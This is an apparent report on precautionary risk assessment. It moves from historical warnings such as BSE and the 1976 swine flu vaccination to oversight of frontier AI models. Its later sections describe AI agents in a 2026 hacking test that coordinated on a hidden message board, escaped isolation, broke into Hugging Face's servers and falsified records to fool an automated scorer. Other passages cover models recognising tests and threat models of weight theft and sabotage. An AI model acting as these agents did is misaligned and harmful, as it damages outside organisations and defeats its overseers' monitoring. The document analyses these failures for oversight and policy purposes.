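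The agency's chapter on genetically modified crops mainly criticised a style of farming, so it is difficult to judge whether it was a false alarm. It also warned about safety. The Nature Institute quotes a passage that compares weak risk assessment of these crops with the mistakes made over asbestos and BSE. Major food regulators still consider the modified foods they have approved to be as safe as ordinary ones. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to relax the rules for plants whose genetic changes conventional breeding could also have produced. Concerns about pest resistance have more support. In 2023, Bruce Tabashnik and colleagues counted 26 cases in which insects had evolved enough resistance to make insecticide-producing crops less effective in the field.

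Four warnings are too few to estimate a rate of false alarms, and the agency chose them. Regulators' decisions are also imperfect evidence of harm, because EU law requires officials to be precautionary. Even so, the mixed results suggest that some of a careful public body's current warnings will be right, some will be wrong and some will be too broad to check.

### The pause in genetic engineering

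Concern about modified organisms began among the scientists who first made them. In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and relatives of the bacterium live in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment.

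In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to pause experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses. Researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace the pause with graded precautions. Riskier experiments would require better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and scientists would still not attempt the most dangerous ones. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into rules for the researchers it funded.

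Further experiments suggested that the standard laboratory bacteria survived poorly in people and that the original fears were exaggerated. The institutes relaxed the rules substantially in 1979 and again in the early 1980s. Nobody has documented an epidemic or a cancer caused by the kind of escaped organism that Berg and his colleagues feared.

For most of the experiments this was probably a false alarm. Researchers later did a vast number of similar experiments under looser rules without an accident, which is evidence against the argument that the strict rules had prevented one. Hansen and Tickner's list omits the case, although the 1976 rules seem to meet their definition. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted the whole affair.

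The mistake did little harm, however, because the pause lasted only seven months and covered a small part of biology, so the researchers could do other work in the meantime. They also wrote rules that officials could loosen as evidence arrived. Grandjean argues that any decision about an environmental hazard should be tentative and open to change in this way. The scientists at Asilomar had an unusually easy task, since few laboratories could do the experiments and no large industry yet depended on them. They also made agreement easier by leaving biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda.

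### Precautions that cause harm

Acting on a warning can injure people as well as waste money. Sunstein (2003) argues that the precautionary principle in its strong form "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment. A principle that forbids any step that might cause significant harm therefore forbids both regulating and not regulating. He thinks people overlook this because they notice losses more than missed benefits, assume that nature is benign, and give too much weight to dangers that come easily to mind.

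In the American debate about nitrites in the 1970s, caution was a reason both to ban them and to keep them. Nitrites in bacon and ham can form chemicals that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, an often fatal kind of food poisoning. In 1978 the Department of Agriculture required bacon makers to use less nitrite and to add a form of vitamin C, or a similar compound, that blocks the reaction that forms the cancer-causing chemicals. Manufacturers eventually reduced the nitrite left in cured meat to about a fifth of its former level without losing the protection against botulism.

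Sunstein's objection defeats a rule that considers only one of the dangers. It is much weaker against Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which requires a precaution to be cost-effective and so allows the harm it might do to be counted. The objection also does not show that the risks on each side are equal. The department escaped the apparent paralysis by finding a third option and comparing how much risk each option carried.

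### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died after a forced march. The virus resembled the strain of 1918 and 1919, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. Previous new strains had usually appeared in small numbers late in one flu season and caused an epidemic in the next. Two expert theories about regular flu cycles also suggested that a major epidemic was due.

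The director of the Center for Disease Control recommended having enough vaccine for the whole population. Only about half the available vaccine had reached anyone during the 1957 epidemic, and he wanted to avoid another late start. On 24 March President Gerald Ford met leading experts, who unanimously supported the plan, and then asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate everyone in the country.

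The unanimous vote overstated the level of agreement. One member of the agency's advisory committee had proposed making the vaccine but storing it until the flu reappeared. According to the minutes, the committee never really discussed this. The director and a few members reportedly considered it during a break and decided that distribution would take too long. British researchers then gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed only minor symptoms, and a study of monkeys also pointed to a mild disease. A test on six people could not rule out a dangerous epidemic, but the results were a reason to reconsider the proposal to store the vaccine.

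The flu did not return. About 40 million of 200 million Americans had received the vaccine by December, when officials suspended the programme because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By the middle of the month they knew of 107 cases, including six deaths. The disease had affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, but fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. At those rates, there would be 200 to 400 cases among 40 million vaccinated people, compared with fewer than 40 if they had not been vaccinated.

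The federal government spent over $100 million on the programme, and state and local agencies spent about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid $83 million in compensation, in addition to legal costs. Hansen and Tickner consider the decision defensible given what scientists knew, and note that it led to a national system for tracking disease and a better understanding of the syndrome. Their defence is convincing for the decision to produce the vaccine, but weaker for the decision to start vaccinating people in the autumn, when the flu had still not spread beyond Fort Dix.

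### When acting on a warning is worthwhile

The rule introduced earlier, *p* > *C*/*H*, assumes that a precaution prevents all of the harm. Few precautions do. If *s* is the share of the harm that action would avert, the expected benefit is *p* × *s* × *H*, and acting is cheaper on average when

*p* > *C* / (*s* × *H*).

The cost of acting, *C*, should include any damage the precaution does, which is how the rule takes account of Sunstein's objection.

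For swine flu, Ford's advisers could estimate *H*, the cost of the harm, from the two most recent epidemics, which had cost the United States about $7 billion in 1957 and $3.9 billion in 1968. A $135 million vaccination campaign that prevented all the damage would have been worthwhile if the probability of an epidemic was above 1.9% using the 1957 figure, or 3.5% using the 1968 figure. If it prevented only half the damage, the thresholds would double to 3.9% and 6.9%. Many experts thought an epidemic considerably more likely than that. The rule therefore supports vaccination over doing nothing, but not over a stockpile, and anyone who applies it to a single proposal can easily miss a better one. Stockpiling the vaccine and waiting for a second outbreak would have reduced the chance of injecting millions of people needlessly, but would have delayed vaccination somewhat if the epidemic came.

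BSE gives a starker comparison. Removing the visibly sick cattle from the food supply in 1987 and early 1988 would have cost about £1.5 million in compensation. The government later expected to spend £4.2 billion on the crisis between 1996 and 2001. If early removal had averted just 1% of that spending, it would have saved £42 million, and the threshold is

1.5 / 42 ≈ 3.6%.

If 10% of the crisis is averted, the threshold falls to about 0.36%. Nobody recorded a probability, but ministry officials who could not say there was no risk to people might reasonably have put it above 3.6%. The share averted is also a guess. The spending followed from the announcement of March 1996, and even a few human deaths might have caused the same collapse in confidence. A 1% chance of avoiding the entire crisis is therefore more realistic than a crisis 1% smaller, but the arithmetic is the same.

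Slaughtering the whole national herd fails the test on the same figures. It would have cost £12 billion to £15 billion, so even if it had been certain to prevent all £4.2 billion of later spending, the threshold would have been between 2.9 and 3.6, above the maximum possible probability of 1.

These sums don't adjust for inflation or for the ten years or so between the two sets of costs. They leave out beef exports worth £700 million a year, the losses of farmers and meat companies, and any spending after 2001. They also treat the harm as either present or absent, whereas real decisions are generally less clear-cut, as the US National Academies point out about cancer-causing substances.

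Above all, they leave out the people who died. Suppose, for illustration, that preventing a death is worth £2 million. The 178 British deaths from vCJD then add about £0.36 billion to *H*, and slaughtering the herd still costs far more than it could save. With the 136,000 deaths at the top of the range published in 2000, *H* would rise to about £276 billion, and even the slaughter would be worthwhile at a probability above roughly 4% to 5%. In 1988 nobody could say which of these death tolls was closer to the truth. Unlike the case for keeping sick cattle out of food, the case for slaughtering the herd depended almost entirely on the death toll.

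## When experts assess the risks of a frontier AI model

The rule *p* > *C*/(*s* × *H*) is useful only if you can estimate *p*, the probability that a feared harm is real. For a frontier AI model, the developer's staff produce most of the evidence for that estimate. Outside specialists have usually joined shortly before release, and they depend on the developer for access. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let outsiders see more, but the law in Europe and California still ties most duties to the release date.

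The date matters because developers use a model before they sell it. An AI agent, which is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself, may be working on the developer's own code before any customer has seen the agent.

### From planning to later use

Before training starts, the developer decides how much computing power and what data to use, and what the model should be able to do. Its staff can only forecast the model's dangers, mostly based on smaller or earlier models. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Officials may therefore hear of a model at this stage, but they cannot veto the plan.

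Training has two main phases. The model first learns to predict text, then goes through reinforcement learning (RL), in which it attempts tasks and software rewards successful attempts. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, which they can test while training continues. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of early company policies by a non-profit that tests AI models, reports that the policies typically call for evaluation before release, after release and during training. The policies also set conditions for halting.

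OpenAI's strictest protection applied late. Its *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards before the release of a model with "High" dangerous capability, but required them during development only at the next level, "Critical". On 7 August 2026, some weeks after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI decided that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached "Critical" in hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not been monitoring every training run in which models used tools.

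Automated monitors now check these runs for signs such as unauthorised access or data theft. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, the company expects them to pause the work. A central control can stop research models from generating output within 35 seconds, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

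Employees then start using the model for practical work and may connect it to the internet, the company's messages and its code. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before this step and another before release. Outsiders have rarely seen a model in internal use, but companies let METR examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR could also read the models' chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning they write before acting. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

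Before OpenAI releases a model, its internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers, and said that assessors had received early checkpoints and final candidates of its o3 model. Their findings could influence OpenAI's decision, but the company did not need their consent.

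Internal assessors sometimes stop a release. According to press interviews cited in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own tests found that the model was more deceptive than the previous version and tended to go beyond what the user had permitted.

After release, customers connect a model to new tools and developers retrain it, so an earlier assessment may no longer apply. A developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, and the European Commission can order a company to restrict or recall a model. But once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, nobody can recall it because other people already have copies.

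### Why an assessment just before release can come too late

In January 2025 METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing before release does not deal with several of the worst risks. Thieves could steal the weights while the developer was still testing the model. An employee could misuse a version that lacked the safeguards meant for customers. The model itself could, for example, sabotage further AI research, copy its own weights out of the company's control, or recruit human helpers by persuasion or coercion. All of this could happen during training or internal use, before the final tests began.

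METR compared AI developers with researchers who study dangerous pathogens. Society requires those researchers to take strong security measures from the start, not only when a product leaves the laboratory. METR also objected to companies keeping their models secret until release, because this may put people at risk without their knowledge or consent.

Commercial pressure also makes a late assessment harder to act on. By the week before launch, the developer has paid for the training and may have told customers when to expect the model. Acting on a serious warning then is much more expensive than acting on the same warning about an early checkpoint, so Collingridge's dilemma arises within the development of a single product.

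Tests before release are still useful because release can increase the number of users from a few thousand employees to many millions of people, including criminals, and testers can look for dangers from that wider use. METR's argument supports adding earlier assessments to these tests.

In January 2025, the argument was largely a prediction. By August 2026, OpenAI had accepted the argument's main premise, writing that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

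### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI researchers adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

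A more specific proposal, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), calls for structured safety documentation, called a safety case, before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review it, and each could veto the run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the managers responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

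The proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the doctor M. de M. Touart wanted for leaded petrol in 1925. But the developer also judges the proof, since everyone with a veto works for the company, which gains from finishing the run. Much therefore depends on whether outsiders can read and challenge the argument.

An outsider might challenge a safety case's assumption that its safeguards fail independently. Suppose a model's isolated test environment, or sandbox, fails to contain it in 1 attempt out of 100, and the monitors miss 1 escape in 100. If these failures are independent, the model escapes unnoticed in 1 attempt out of 10,000. But a model skilled enough to escape may also be skilled enough to hide what it is doing. If the monitors miss every escape, the model escapes unnoticed in 1 attempt out of 100. A safety case that multiplies the two failure rates therefore needs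 evidence that the failures are independent.

OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The September guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning (RL) training, not internal use or release (The Indian Express, *OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). By 18 November the company had reported introducing safety cases.

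### What the rules require, and when

| Rule | Status | Duties around release | Other duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its voluntary Code of Practice | In force for these models since 2 August 2025; Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 | Evaluate the model and reduce serious risks; signatories of the Code send the Commission a report before release | Under the Code, lighter tests at set points in development, a fresh look at the report at least every six months for the most capable models, and incident reports within 2 to 15 days |
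| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Large developers publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and of outside evaluators' role | Summaries to the state of risks from internal use, normally every three months; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large developers publish a safety framework and follow it | Incident reports within 72 hours |
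| White House accord | Voluntary; signed 29 September 2026 | No stated timing | Monitor models' capabilities and behaviour; work with an independent outside evaluator |

Other states have also taken up the subject, including Illinois with SB 315. None of the four rules in the table requires a developer to get government approval before training or releasing a model. The European Code expects companies to use independent evaluators unless they can show that a model is as safe as one already assessed, or they cannot find anyone qualified. SB 53 requires developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any.

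The rules are weakest on internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its European and Californian duties, applies its risk process to externally released models. It extends the process to internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. California's quarterly summaries are therefore an important addition, even though the developer writes them.

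The White House accord, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, has even less force. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes it as a one-page document that does not explain how the independent reviews should work. The companies are trying to fill that gap themselves, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027.

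A company can also change its own promises. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the promise to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Supporters of this change can argue that a careful developer that pauses alone may hand the lead to less careful ones. But if every company adopts the same condition, none will be committed to pausing in a close race, when companies are most tempted to skimp on safety. Only an agreement or a law that binds all of them would solve this problem.

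### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company and publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise, under which evaluators would have access like an employee's. The evaluators could then follow a model through training, instead of testing it in the last weeks before launch.

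Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

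The negotiations were difficult. Reuters reported that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications, although three days later Anthropic seemed to have softened its position with some evaluators. Anthropic told Reuters that its past evaluators control their own conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

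At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, the dismissals could discourage other staff from talking to evaluators.

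On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI must confirm what employees say before Apollo can publish it, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
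| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run, including failures its own tests missed | METR sets priorities within the agreed access; narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's internal tests of model behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no published results about models that are only in internal use |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

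Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the conditions of the assessment. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. The assessment staff need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can refuse requests for access and ask for redactions. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it will give the unredacted report to the safety committee of OpenAI's board.

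Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI keeps too much control over what the assessors can see. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues the access falls well short of Altman's pledge. He adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The critics are right about the pledge, since Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

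The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most important restriction for timing. Evaluators may find a danger while a model is still in internal use, but Transluce can tell only OpenAI and its board committee. The public would have to wait until release, if the company released the model at all. The agreement lets outsiders assess models earlier, but it does little to speed up official recognition of a harm.

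### A trial that took longer than a model generation

Some questions about AI take months to answer well, such as whether a chatbot could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. AI models do well on written biology tests, but laboratory work also requires manual skills, so researchers need to watch people attempt it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet. Participants worked alone on harmless tasks that resembled the steps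 of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The judges did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 who had the internet but no AI (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the rate without AI is 6.6%, that interval corresponds to a rate with AI of between about 1.6% and 17%. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters and with AI more than doubling it.

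The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% at the usual 5% significance threshold, they would have needed about 320 people in each group.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached that step. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned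 one.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks. It gives little information about small or moderate effects and does not show what a trained biologist could do with the same models. The paper warns against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

The trial is even weaker evidence about newer models. OpenAI released GPT-5 before the trial had finished, and the paper did not appear until 18 February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session. By the autumn OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. The null result might still hold for these later models, but somebody would have to test them to find out. A minister who cites the trial in late 2026 as evidence that current models are safe would have "no evidence of harm" only because nobody has tested those models for it.

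Faster trials would help only partly, because cells take time to grow. A laboratory could keep the equipment, tasks and judges ready and test each new generation of models as early as possible, starting with internal versions. It would then have comparable results over several years, which would make even a modest rise in the success rate easier to notice.

### What a clean test can show

Most AI tests are faster and cheaper than this trial, but it is hard to predict real behaviour from them. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results mean much outside a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that testing several agents together adds more sources of variation.

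The rule of three, introduced with the DES trial, shows how weak the evidence from testing can be. If evaluators run an agent 3,000 times and see no harmful action, the true rate of harmful actions could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, an agent that customers run a million times would act harmfully about 1,000 times. This limit assumes that the test runs resemble ordinary use. A model may recognise a test and behave better than usual, in which case evaluators learn almost nothing from the runs about its ordinary behaviour.

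OpenAI's September guidelines recommend tracking how often models recognise tests and blocking further progress if the rate exceeds a set threshold. They also recommend hiding a model's chain of thought from automated graders. A model that loses rewards for writing down a plan to cheat might learn to cheat without writing it down, and monitors would then lose one of their best sources of evidence.

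Developers also control much of what outsiders can examine. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood investigated OpenAI for six days over three visits, though they had planned for two days. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. They stood by their conclusions and praised the access they eventually received, but admitted that fear of deterring other companies from inviting evaluators had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

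### Continuous monitoring, cost and secrecy

A frontier model and its uses keep changing, so approving it once is not enough. METR designed its Frontier Risk Report to be repeated at intervals and to cover whole companies, regardless of what they were about to release. The Montreal Protocol's scheduled assessments are a precedent, but their four-year interval would be far too long for frontier AI. OpenAI was considering GPT-6.1 Astra for release less than a month after GPT-6 Astra, so even the six-monthly review in the European Code could miss several versions.

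Monitoring between reviews is expensive. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing cost of the models it monitors. The company also reports that tighter security has caused great expense and delay. It halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after an agent bypassed network restrictions on 20 September. A developer that takes on this expense and delay alone is at a disadvantage against one that does not, which is a good argument for requiring every frontier developer to monitor its models.

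False alarms add to the work of monitoring. Suppose a company monitors a million agent sessions, ten of which are dangerous. Its monitor catches nine of the ten but also flags one in every 1,000 harmless sessions. Staff would receive about 1,009 alerts, fewer than 1% of them real. Checking them would take about 500 hours at half an hour each, and tired reviewers might start to dismiss alerts without looking closely. OpenAI therefore uses faster detectors first and sends only suspicious cases to slower, more powerful ones. This reduces the work, but each additional filter may also discard a real warning.

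Developers need to review a model each time before they give it more access, because even a good monitor may detect harm too late to undo it. If somebody steals a model's weights, for example, an alert 30 minutes later will not get them back. Developers also need to monitor the model afterwards, because the review will sometimes be wrong.

The companies' other objection is that outsiders could reveal trade secrets. Evaluators who work inside one company might take what they learn to a rival, so the companies have discussed having employees observe them and barring them from working at two companies at once. The concern is reasonable, since training methods are worth a lot of money. However, evaluators sometimes need the information a company most wants to protect in order to judge the risk. For example, how a developer rewards its models during training may explain why the models cheat.

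Companies could give an evaluator's unredacted report to a public body that does not compete with them. This would protect their secrets while letting someone outside the company see the evidence. California already receives summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models, but the developers write them. The evaluator's report would give officials better evidence, provided they had staff who could understand it and the power to act on it.

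## Unauthorised actions by AI agents during tests and training in 2026

On 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its agents were responsible. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the day after. In other cases that year, months passed before the public learned of an agent's unauthorised action.

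A gap like this can arise because a developer is slow to notice what its agents have done, in which case it needs better monitoring. It can also arise because the developer notices but is slow to tell anyone, and the remedy is then a duty to report or more willingness to disclose embarrassing incidents.

### Nine days in July

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI runs such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs, and switches off some existing safeguards so that the results show the model's full ability. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

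Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from each other and off the internet. On 8 July they began leaving messages for one another on an internal service, and some of the agents reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions. The only customer content the investigators found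 the agents had opened was five datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests.

Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about a different attack, in which agents had taken control of part of its own research computers. While investigating, staff found login credentials for Hugging Face among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of its own break-in. The two companies then realised that they were probably investigating the same event.

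OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in to connect it with its agents, and then told Hugging Face within hours, so almost all of the delay was in noticing. OpenAI might have taken much longer if the agents had not also attacked OpenAI itself, or if Hugging Face had not caught the intrusion on its own.

### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before the attack:

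- Around 26 May, 46 days before the first break-in, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were again using a shared service to exchange messages. The staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after the service had crashed, staff found that agents had gained an administrator's control over it. They took it offline, repaired the faults they had found and reported one to the software's maker.
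- On 7 July OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. By 8 July agents were back on the internet.

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It may be unfair to judge the staff who handled the June alert with hindsight, since OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. The decision to restart the tests on 7 July is harder to defend, because the company had learned two days earlier that agents in this test had taken over an internal service.

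OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. This is another case of institutional ignorance, but Britain's agriculture ministry restricted information about BSE on purpose, whereas OpenAI describes a failure to pass information on. Outsiders have not been able to check OpenAI's account.

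Warnings also came from outside OpenAI. METR had argued in January 2025 that models could be dangerous before release. Its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, drawn from an assessment in February and March 2026, includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its own models. METR also judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating. In December 2025, researchers working with Alibaba's ROME model had noticed agents trying to mine cryptocurrency without permission, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. These warnings gave developers reason to expect that an agent under test might act outside its task, though none predicted an attack by hundreds of cooperating agents.

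### Had anyone assessed the danger of the test?

OpenAI used ExploitGym as part of a risk assessment, to judge what a model could do in the hands of customers. It also gave some thought to whether the test itself could harm outsiders, since it designed the test environment to prevent uncontrolled connections to the outside world. It says it balanced security against usefulness according to its understanding of the threat at the time. But its technical report describes no separate assessment of what might happen to other companies if the barriers failed.

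In a letter of 4 August published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), a group of American state attorneys general criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that its supposedly isolated environment was isolated, despite the severe risks of the test.

The omission matters because a hacking test is most dangerous when the model does well. OpenAI gave the agents a strong incentive to break into software, removed some of the usual restraints and set some tasks that may be impossible. METR's comparison with pathogen research applies to such a test. With little effort, OpenAI could have identified any impossible tasks or decided beforehand which events would end the run.

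### What the outside reviewers could examine

On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results of the review by METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The reviewers had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke at some length to nine of the company's researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing.

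They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never found the board. But of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. In their chains of thought, they described the attack as outside their task and unethical, but also as useful to the group.

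Hugging Face's investigators and OpenAI thought that the agents were looking for answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly looking for information about the automated scorer. The agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers, but they assumed that the scorer would reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI had apparently never switched on such a check, so the attack would not have improved their scores.

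The reviewers also found that at least 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done. Every falsification they spotted was a small trial meant to mislead the scorer, and they saw no attempt to fool human readers. They could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

This is good evidence of what the agents did in a single week, but much weaker evidence of the causes, because OpenAI set the dates and agreed a list of seven questions with the reviewers. The reviewers could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. The review did not cover the events of May, the safeguards, OpenAI's own response, the effect of training on the agents' behaviour, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. The public must rely on OpenAI's account of all five. OpenAI could also redact confidential material, although the reviewers say they flagged every redaction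 important to their conclusions.

### Slow to notice or slow to tell

The other incidents of 2026 caused less damage or received less study, and outsiders know less about their timing.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | Hugging Face found it and disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July; outside review on 26 August |
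| Access to Australia's Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | Not stated | Government told on 10 September, 84 days later |
| Payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet (OpenAI) | 26 June | September | OpenAI disclosed it in October |
| Three breaches of outside organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Not stated | Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July |
| Gemini incident (Google) | May | Not stated | Confirmed in September |
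| Contact with an outside chatbot during training (OpenAI) | 20 September | Within minutes, according to California | OpenAI disclosed it in late September |

An OpenAI agent reached non-public data belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Denar's Macedonian article *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор*. The length of the delay, 84 days, does not show whether OpenAI failed to notice the breach until September, which would make the delay mostly a failure of monitoring, or knew in June and left a government unaware of it for most of the summer.

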